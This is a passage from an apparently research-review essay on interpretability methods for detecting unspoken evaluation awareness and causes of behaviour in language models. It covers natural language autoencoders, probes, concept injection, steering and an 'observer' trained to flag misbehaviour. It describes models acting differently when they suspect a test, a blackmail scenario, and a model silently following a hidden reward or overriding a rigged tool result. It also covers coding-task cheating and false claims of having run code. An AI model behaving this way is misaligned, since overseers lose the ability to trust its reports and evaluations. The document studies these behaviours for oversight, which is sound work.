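Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the descriptions into a measurement as follows.

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. They ran the NLA on the activation at each token, which gave 50 descriptions.
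3. A grader decided whether each description referred to a test or benchmark.
4. They flagged the transcript as evaluation-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

The grader was difficult to design because a description can mention a task's format without implying a test. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions used to test models, so "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader.

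They applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic gives some of the individual rates: 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

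For comparison, the measure flagged two of 50 (4%) internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this as the approximate noise level. But with so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% is not clearly above the noise. The 26% on SWE-bench is much more convincing evidence of a rate above the noise.

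### What the 50-token rule does to the numbers

Flagging a transcript for a single description magnifies small error rates. If the NLA and grader together produce a false alarm with probability p at each token, and the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

For p = 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. So one mistake per thousand descriptions could explain the 4% on Claude Code. If the mistakes cluster in a few transcripts, the share of transcripts with at least one mistake is lower.

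The 186 hand-graded descriptions are too few to show that the grader's error rate is as low as one in a thousand. A grader that wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. The low flag rates on real traffic rule out such a high error rate there. But descriptions of exam questions are much closer to the grader's borderline, so false alarms may be more common on the benchmarks than on the controls.

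The size of the result also depends on the choice to sample 50 tokens per transcript. If flagged descriptions were spread independently over the SWE-bench transcripts, a rate of 26% would mean that about 0.6% of descriptions mention a test. For the same model, sampling ten tokens per transcript would then have given a rate of about 6%, and sampling 500 about 95%.

### The blackmail test

The blackmail test was the only one where Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On that test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion, although a measure of unspoken awareness should also detect awareness the model puts in writing.

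Sampling explains part of this. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and only a few mention the test. If 30 tokens out of 3,000 discuss it, a random sample of 50 misses all of them about 60% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at tokens right next to the written remarks, and the descriptions there did not mention a test either. They leave the reason to future work. This failure is serious because the written remarks are the closest thing this experiment has to ground truth.

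*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a later study of a smaller model, found that descriptions named a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when the model had invented a fact, descriptions were about equally likely to mention this at any point in the invented passage. Sampling positions at random works for information that is spread out like this, but would usually miss a suspicion that appears at only one or two positions.

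Averaging neighbouring activations before describing them has the same limitation. It made the invented facts easier to find, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the invented passage, but it made the secret words harder to find.

### Three manipulations in place of an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of what the model suspected, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether their measure changed in the expected direction.

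In the simplest comparison, the measure was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. This would be expected if it tracks suspicion, but evaluations differ from real use in many other ways, including subject and format. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can evidently respond to testing as a topic when the model has no reason to think it is being tested.

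They also steered the model with a vector computed as the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They added this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation length, and sampled responses on six evaluations. On all six, adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, even on benchmarks where the model never wrote about a test.

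The increase is weak evidence, since the researchers also added the vector at the layer the NLA reads. The NLA may have described what they put there, just as an activation oracle described an injected pirate vector. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that some of the original flags depended on a component the model's activations already shared with its activations on a prompt about testing.

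For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a GPQA question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that none of the three manipulations checks whether the state is a belief about being tested. A state that encoded only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The objection is strongest for the rewritten prompts, because turning a GPQA question into a chat message removes the format that the grader counts as awareness.

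A better test would vary format and suspicion separately. For example, one prompt could be an exam question that a student pastes into a chat and says is homework, and another could be an evaluation that looks like an everyday request but contains one implausible detail. The homework prompt should score higher than the evaluation if the measure tracks format, and lower if it tracks suspicion.

### A direction but not a probability

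Even if the measure responds to suspicion, the manipulations can't establish how much suspicion a given rate represents. They support the claim that the measure flags a larger share of transcripts when the model assigns a higher probability to being in a test. But the 26% flagged on SWE-bench could correspond to a probability of 10% or 90%, and the measure would rise and fall as predicted in either case.

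Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they have no evidence that the measure is calibrated, that nobody should read a rate of 20% as a 20% degree of belief, and that the 50-token rule is arbitrary. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Comparing the same evaluation under two conditions is safer than comparing two evaluations. SWE-bench may score higher than another benchmark on a measure of suspicion because the model is more suspicious, the benchmark's format is easier to name, or the model's responses show the suspicion at more positions. Comparing original and rewritten versions of one benchmark removes some of these differences, but not the difference in format.

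Recalibration, as with the secret words, would require labels: transcripts for which someone knows whether the model suspected a test.

### Why not ask the model?

A simpler method is to show the model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute figures in which the answers differ widely from what models write unprompted. Asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated less often, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked.

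Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this ambiguity as their first reason for preferring the NLA. A model that answers a follow-up question can combine clues from the whole transcript that it had not combined while responding. They speculate that the verbalizer has less opportunity to do this because it receives only one activation. They also note that a deceptive model might not answer a follow-up question honestly. Training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation, so it might report a suspicion that the target would hide.

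Neither advantage has direct experimental support. The same work acknowledges elsewhere that the verbalizer could infer things the activation does not encode. A single activation may also carry enough of the context for the verbalizer to conclude that the text looks like a test when the target model has not drawn that conclusion.

### A model with a planted signal

Probes, another option, have the same problem with labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used activations to separate 200 evaluation prompts from 200 real chat prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model tested. The labels show where a prompt came from, not how the model interpreted it. Real users sometimes test a chatbot with jailbreaks, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

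Researchers have trained models to react visibly to tests, which provides a label for each response. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams used coding models trained to write Python type hints, which are optional annotations, more often in settings that look like evaluations. After they removed every detected mention of evaluation from one model's reasoning, its rate of type hints was still 7.0 percentage points higher in those settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points.

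The November 2026 model organism extends the idea beyond coding. Its creators fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The fine-tuned model added the symbol but also discussed it at length in its reasoning. Further training on edited examples removed most of this discussion and kept the symbol in the answer. With a system prompt saying it was one of the company's models, its reasoning mentioned that a question seemed like a test 3.4% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the original Qwen.

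How often the symbol appears depends on what the model is told. It appeared in 5% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in 94% when the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. When the prompt stated that it was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of responses on every dataset.

Without such a statement, the symbol mostly appears on questions that look like exam questions. It appeared on 99.7% of items in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Across datasets, it was more common on prompts where the original Qwen had said the question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where Qwen had inferred that the user meant to evaluate it (−0.09). On simulated office scenarios that include blackmail, it appeared in 0.4% of responses even when the model was told it was being evaluated. So the symbol is least useful for the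 kind of test that motivated the NLA measure.

### How the detectors scored

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every detector from the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant. They compared:

- ten linear probes;
- 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce later, and here compared words such as "benchmark" with words such as "customer";
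- an activation oracle, asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

All three worked best just before the model began its reasoning. The AUROC of the best version of each, chosen by its median over four datasets, was:

| Dataset | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Oracle with adapter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
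| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with varied test cues) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers (requests edited to hint at a test) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

These figures are inflated because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the scores. To check the probes, they applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions, and the 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, better than the detectors did.

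The untrained copy (last column) separated the cases about as well as the trained oracle, but in the wrong direction. Its AUROC of 0.362 is below 0.5, which means that its scores rank cases backwards. Reversing them gives 0.638, slightly above the oracle's 0.632. Someone without labels could not know to reverse the scores, so the oracle's training was useful, but it may have added little information.

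The experiment also shows that a signal can pass a steering test and still fail as a detector. The most effective direction for steering the model was a probe direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts about testing and real use. On HarmBench, steering along it raised the rate of the symbol from 5% to 41%, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate to 0.2%. Yet as a detector at the same position as in the table, it had a median AUROC of 0.485, no better than guessing. Average rates that move as expected therefore don't show that a method can tell which individual prompts a model treated as tests.

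This does not refute the NLA measure, because the study didn't test an NLA, and separating prompts within one dataset is harder than comparing average rates between datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the symbol is only a proxy for awareness. But it labels every response, so calibration can be measured. The study reports only AUROC and leaves calibration to future work. A useful next experiment would be to train an NLA on the original Qwen, apply the 50-token rule to tokens before the symbol, and count how often its flags match the symbol.

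## Testing whether a reading identifies a cause

Even if an NLA's flags matched the § symbol perfectly, an auditor would learn only when that model suspected a test, not whether the suspicion affected its other behavior. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle while the descriptions of its activations referred to the scenario as constructed. It may have declined because it suspected a test, or it might have declined anyway.

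A reading such as "the model suspects a test" can involve two causal claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a state inside the target caused the interpreter's report, so a different state would have led to a different report. The second is that the state caused the target's behaviour.

### Decodable but unused

A model whose activation has only two numbers, a and b, is enough to show the problem. Let a be 1 if the user is a doctor and 0 otherwise. Let b be 1 if the message is full of medical terms and 0 otherwise. The model follows one rule:

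write a technical reply if b = 1, and a plain one if b = 0

Suppose that in all the available conversations, doctors use medical terms and nobody else does. The activation is then (1, 1) for doctors and (0, 0) for everyone else. A probe that reads a identifies doctors every time and also predicts the type of reply every time. But a has no effect on the reply, so an interpreter that reports "the model thinks the user is a doctor" would seem to explain the reply without identifying its cause. Setting a to 0 turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the reply is still technical. Setting b to 0 instead gives (1, 0), and the reply becomes plain.

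Steering can mislead in the same way. Researchers often build a "doctor" vector by subtracting the average activation of other users from the average activation of doctors, which here gives (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1). Adding this vector to another user's activation makes the reply technical, which suggests that the reply depends on the user's profession, even though the whole effect comes from b.

Researchers argued about this with probes well before anyone trained an interpreter. In the late 2010s, many studies recovered grammatical properties from language models' activations, and critics objected that the models might not use them. Some researchers then began deleting a property from the activations to see whether the model's predictions changed. Correlated features are still a problem for probes. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) responds by predicting the activation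 from several known features, the reverse of what a probe does, and compares how much each contributes. This method measures what an activation contains but doesn't test what later layers do with it.

The gap between what a probe can recover and what the model answers can be large. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered incorrectly, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

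### An error signal that doesn't fix errors

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's activations to predict whether the model's written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). Even at the end of the first reasoning step, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given the text of that step.

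Yuan and colleagues then tried to use this signal to improve the answers, in four ways:

- **Deleting the direction.** They changed each activation h to h − α(h·w)w, where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. At α = 1 this removes the direction completely, like setting a to 0. Accuracy went from 53% to 55% on the 3B model and from 60% to 61% on a 7B model. Other values of α changed it by between −6 and +4 points.
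- **Choosing among attempts.** They generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model got 62% right this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer.
- **Trying again.** Asking the model to revise every answer cost 3 points. Asking it to revise only the answers that were actually wrong gained 1 point.
- **Patching.** They took activations from a correct solution and inserted them while the model was writing a new one. An equal blend of the two sets of activations cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

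They conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them. Only the first experiment tests this directly. Choosing among attempts and asking for revisions don't change the signal, and patching whole activations disrupts much more than the signal. On the problems used for patching, subtracting only the error direction left the 3B model at 65% but raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. The 7B percentages fit a set of 15 problems, so the gain is probably two problems. The results support the narrower conclusion that this direction has little effect on accuracy.

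Much of the probe's success probably came from detecting how hard a problem was. It separated right from wrong solutions very well across different problems, but was little better than chance at picking a right solution from several attempts at the same problem (and slightly worse than chance on the 7B model). Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because wrong attempts did get higher average error scores than right attempts at the same problem.

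A signal can also have effects that an experiment doesn't measure. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 27B could recognise mistakes in trivia answers. Corrupting the answer in the prompt almost eliminated this ability, and patching showed that the activations at a single token position were sufficient for it. So an internal confidence signal can help a model notice an error even if a signal like the one Yuan and colleagues found doesn't help it avoid one. The position wasn't necessary, because another position carried the same information. An experiment that deletes one copy of a signal and sees no change may have missed a second copy.

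### Planting a state to see whether the report changes

Whether a state causes a report is easier to test, because a researcher can create the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models that had no special training as interpreters. The model reports on its own activations, so it is both the target and the interpreter. Lindsey calls the method concept injection:

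1. Record the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for other words. The result is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector at one layer while the model processes the question and writes its answer.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports a thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before using the word.

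Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When nothing was injected, the production models reported a thought in none of 100 trials, so the false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

Injecting a concept vector might simply make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because the vector makes it more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Random vectors led the model to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much higher strength.

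Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread", whether or not the model has detected anything about its own state. In *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention produces an accurate report without depending on the state the report is supposed to describe. The yes-or-no part of Lindsey's test is less vulnerable to this problem, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. In a later edit, Morris and Plunkett accept that this part may also be vulnerable.

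Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a model can detect an injected concept without correctly naming it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the concept injected.

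Their controls also showed more yes-bias than Lindsey's. At one layer and injection strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are weak evidence.

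*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the route from the injection to the report in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default, and an injection weakens them. When the researchers restored these features to their usual level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's success at naming the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. These results are good evidence that the injection causes the "yes" through a specific internal mechanism, and that naming relies mostly on other mechanisms.

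An internal state can cause a report even when the report's content is wrong. A model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations may detect that something is unusual and then invent the details. Trained interpreters do better on content, since swapping one planted secret for another usually changed the word they named. But both kinds of test use artificial states. Lindsey points out that injection puts a model in a situation it never encounters in training or ordinary use, and a naturally occurring state may be much weaker.

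### Editing a description and steering with the difference

An NLA's reconstructor turns text into activations, so a researcher can edit a description and use the result to steer the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line, which suggests that the model had already planned the ending.

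1. They took the description at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they subtracted one from the other: Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).
3. They added the difference to the target's activation at the line break only: new h = h + α·|h|·Δ/|Δ|.
4. They let the model finish the poem.

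The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the program adds a vector of length 5. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, in about equal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly half. Some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

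This shows that the vector affects the ending, but not that it gave the model a new plan. The researchers had written both "mouse" and "house" into the description, so the vector may have just made those words more likely, as a bread vector makes "bread" more likely. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", which fits that explanation better than it fits a change of rhyme. The vector also both removes "rabbit" and adds "mouse", so removing the rabbit without adding another animal would better test whether the original plan produced the original ending.

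The layer may also have been wrong for Opus 4.6. Replacing its activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5. For that model, the researchers used an NLA at the layer where an earlier study had located the planning.

In their other experiment, the edit does not contain the answer. The user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward for even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without that line and almost always an even one with it, and it never mentions the reward. A reward for even numbers appeared in the NLA's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the code, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that one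 token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

The model always answered with a number, and it gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the poem because the change from "reward" to "penalty" doesn't name the new answer. A vector that only made penalty-related words more likely would not shift the answer from 42 to 37, so the effect must pass through something that connects the reward to the model's choice of number. The comparison with the random vector also makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the same kind would have worked as well.

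This result doesn't show that the steered model believed even numbers carried a penalty. The user had asked for an odd number, so a vector that made the model ignore the reward, or focus more on the user, would have the same effect. Having the user ask for any whole number could help separate these explanations. A model that believed in the penalty should favour odd numbers more than it usually does, while a model that ignored the reward should make its usual choice. A vector from an unrelated edit would also be a stricter control than a random one, because later layers may respond more to meaningful directions of any kind.

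Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the underlying behaviour brittle. Changing the size of the reward greatly changes how often Opus 4.6 gives an even number, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### A wrong result from a tool

A third case uses a separate method to check the reading. A user gives Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asks it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reports 491 and doesn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then used that answer in place of the tool's.

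Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each internal feature contributes to a particular output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool. Both this early result and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the early one contributed more.

The graph supports the account of where 491 came from without relying on the NLA, but it estimates effects without intervening on the model. A direct test would be to suppress the early "ends in 91" features and see whether the model switches to 492. The graph also doesn't confirm everything in the descriptions, some of which referred to deception. Those references appeared only as the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their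 interpretation is plausible, but the timing is the only evidence for it.

### What successful steering leaves open

Large interventions can produce the expected behaviour in the wrong way. The two-number model shows how, if its rule is allowed to vary. Each row of this table is a different rule, and each column after the first is an experiment on a, the number for "doctor":

| Rule for a technical reply | Delete a: (1, 1) → (0, 1) | Push a far: (0, 0) → (4, 0) | Set a to its usual value: (0, 0) → (1, 0) |
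|---|---|---|---|
| b is at least 1 | No change | No change | No change |
| b is at least 1, or a is at least 3 | No change | Becomes technical | No change |
| a or b is at least 1 | No change | Becomes technical | Becomes technical |
| a is at least 1 | Becomes plain | Becomes technical | Becomes technical |

Under the rule with a threshold of 3, *a* has no effect in ordinary use because it never goes above 1. Pushing *a* above 3 still makes the reply technical, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often move activations outside their normal range, and gives synthetic examples in which this activates a hidden pathway and produces the expected behaviour. Such a shift can also be harmless, if later layers don't respond to the directions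 involved. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Setting *a* to a value it normally takes exposes the hidden pathway. The equivalent test for an NLA edit would be whether the steered activation still resembles activations from ordinary text. An added vector half as long as the activation is large enough to make this worth checking.

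Under the rule "a or b is at least 1", a doctor's message supplies two causes, either of which would be enough. Deleting one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately could conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks and that standard interventions systematically miss it. Networks also have backup components that take over when the main one stops working. Steering a backup component can change the output even though that component had no part in producing the original behaviour. Similarly, the poem experiment shows that adding a mouse-related vector is enough to produce "mouse", which is weaker than showing that a plan for "rabbit" produced "rabbit".

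### Scoring explanations by the changes they predict

A different kind of test changes the prompt rather than the target's internals. If an explanation identifies the cause of a behaviour, it should help someone predict what happens when the prompt changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to score activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders on behaviour that nobody had planted.

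One of their examples uses a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b and left the rest of the code alone. The names "max" and "min" evidently caused the mistake.

An automated system called CHIVE finds such cases:

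1. The target answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question to measure it.
3. Opus runs about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures the behaviour again.
4. A judge discards investigations whose experiments don't support the proposed explanation.

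The researchers turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop the claims in between. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of a difference can reach about 13 points, so the gap limits how many labels are due to chance. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that Opus had selected as worth trying.

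A second model, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some runs, it can also query one of the three interpretability tools up to five times. It can't edit the prompt or steer the target, since that would amount to running the experiment. The AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B was:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
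|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B, and more queries or more token positions didn't change the result for Opus. Inexperience with the tools is unlikely to explain these results, because Karvonen led the original oracle work and Ong was a lead author on the NLA study.

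The predictors did take the tools' output into account. Each tool reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus 4.8's answers, mostly to "this edit won't matter". With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The tools rarely stated the causal link. The NLA's descriptions said that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 sampled true claims (0.6%). They usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, so the predictor had to guess whether the two were connected. In one case, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's name that was also the default value in an unrelated tool's description. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. But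 the change eliminated the behaviour, because Gemma had been copying the default.

These tools had done much better at finding planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. The causes in their test are ordinary features of the prompt, such as a parameter name. An interpreter that lists what is in an activation may include the right feature among many others without indicating which one mattered.

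They also re-examined four case studies from the NLA work, including the poem and the rigged tool. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Both models put the right explanation of the 491 answer first in all ten attempts. Across the four cases, the right explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The NLA's readings may still be correct, but in these cases they mainly supported explanations that could be guessed without them.

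The test favours a predictor that reads the text, because every cause it covers is something a prompt edit can change. Nobody knows how high a score a perfect reading of the activations would allow. The researchers can't say whether the causal link is missing from the activations or is present but not reported by the tools. If it is present, training the tools on these experiments might help.

Karvonen and colleagues regard their result mainly as a warning about harder cases, where no edit changes only the factor being tested. To test whether suspicion kept Opus 4.6 from blackmailing Kyle, a researcher would have to remove the suspicion and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. Neither rewriting the prompt nor steering is sure to do that.

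## What sharing weights with the target adds and risks

The predictors in the counterfactual test were outside models that read about Gemma or Qwen. A copy of the target has an advantage over them because it tends to do what the target does. So far, this shared knowledge has mostly been a drawback in interpreters, since it lets them answer correctly without reading the activations. But an auditor who asks how the target would behave wants that knowledge, whichever activation it came from.

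### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* builds on this advantage by giving Qwen3.6-27B a third role, the observer, beside the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant, which never receives the questions or answers. Unlike an activation oracle, the observer processes the whole conversation, using the weights it shares with the assistant.

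The training checks the observer's answers against what the assistant does:

1. **Predicting replies.** The researchers sampled five replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions and answers about what they had in common. The observer gets only the prompt and has to predict, for example, how the reply will begin.
2. **Explaining replies.** They told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as a persona, sampled a reply and removed the instruction. The observer has to answer questions about the reply without it.
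3. **Reasoning about changes.** In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the observer predicts how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. It also picks the assistant's likely reply from a list that includes descriptions of other models' replies.

During training, the researchers also pushed the assistant's own replies back towards those of the original Qwen. For the questions about edited prompts, the observer states a probability p and receives

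reward = 1 − (p − y)²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, except that y is a measured rate instead of 1 or 0. If the behaviour appears in k of ten replies to the edited prompt, y is (k + ½)/11. If k is 2, y is 0.23, so an answer of 20% earns 0.999 and an answer of 90% earns 0.55. Because ten replies are limited evidence, the added half keeps y between 0.045 and 0.955, so an answer of 0% or 100% always loses at least a little reward.

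### Five tests of oversight

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that its training did not cover:

- adopting the user's opinion in a moral judgement;
- giving a different answer to a science question when the user states a harmful purpose;
- cheating on coding tasks;
- falsely claiming to be human or to have run code;
- shifting a numerical estimate because an irrelevant bet depends on it.

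| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training, applied to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant on examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, an outside model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger outside model, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, another larger outside model, trained on the same data | 0.647 |

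With a prompt that told the model to answer truthfully in a specially marked passage, honesty training reached 0.884, which is closer to the observer's score than the table shows. The remaining gap came entirely from the test with irrelevant bets, where the observer scored 0.890 and the honesty-trained model 0.767. Both averaged about 0.91 over the other four tests.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

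The researchers take the low scores of the two trained outside models as evidence that sharing weights helps, but their detailed results make this comparison look less fair. On false claims about being human or running code, Inkling-Small scored between 0.58 and 0.63 depending on its training settings, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 without special training. An outside reader evidently needs no access to Qwen to do well on that test, so something else must have lowered Inkling-Small's score. The answer format may be partly responsible, since on one half of the test with bets, Inkling-Small never put as much as 95% of its probability on the permitted answers.

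Inkling-Small also beat the observer at detecting changed answers to science questions, scoring 0.83 to 0.85 against the observer's 0.814. Its mean of 0.684 is also missing from the detailed results, where its best mean is 0.663.

The moral judgements are better evidence that sharing weights helps. The observer scored 0.863 on them, compared with at most 0.632 for the trained outside models and 0.697 for GLM-5.3 on a smaller sample. The observer also had a large lead on the test with bets. Both tests require predicting what the assistant would have answered to a different prompt, where a copy should benefit most from having the same habits. Training GLM-5.3 on the observer's data would show how much of the lead is due to the training alone.

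The observer doesn't seem to need the exact activations behind a reply. In the main tests, the original Qwen wrote the transcripts, while the observer ran on the fine-tuned version and so computed its own activations over a slightly different model's text. Its mean AUROC was no better, at 0.899, on transcripts by the fine-tuned assistant, whose weights it shares exactly. There could still be a gain from exact sharing that this figure doesn't show, because the fine-tuned assistant behaved differently from the one in the training data. But the simplest reading is that the observer benefits from resembling the assistant.

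### Why the stated percentages did worse

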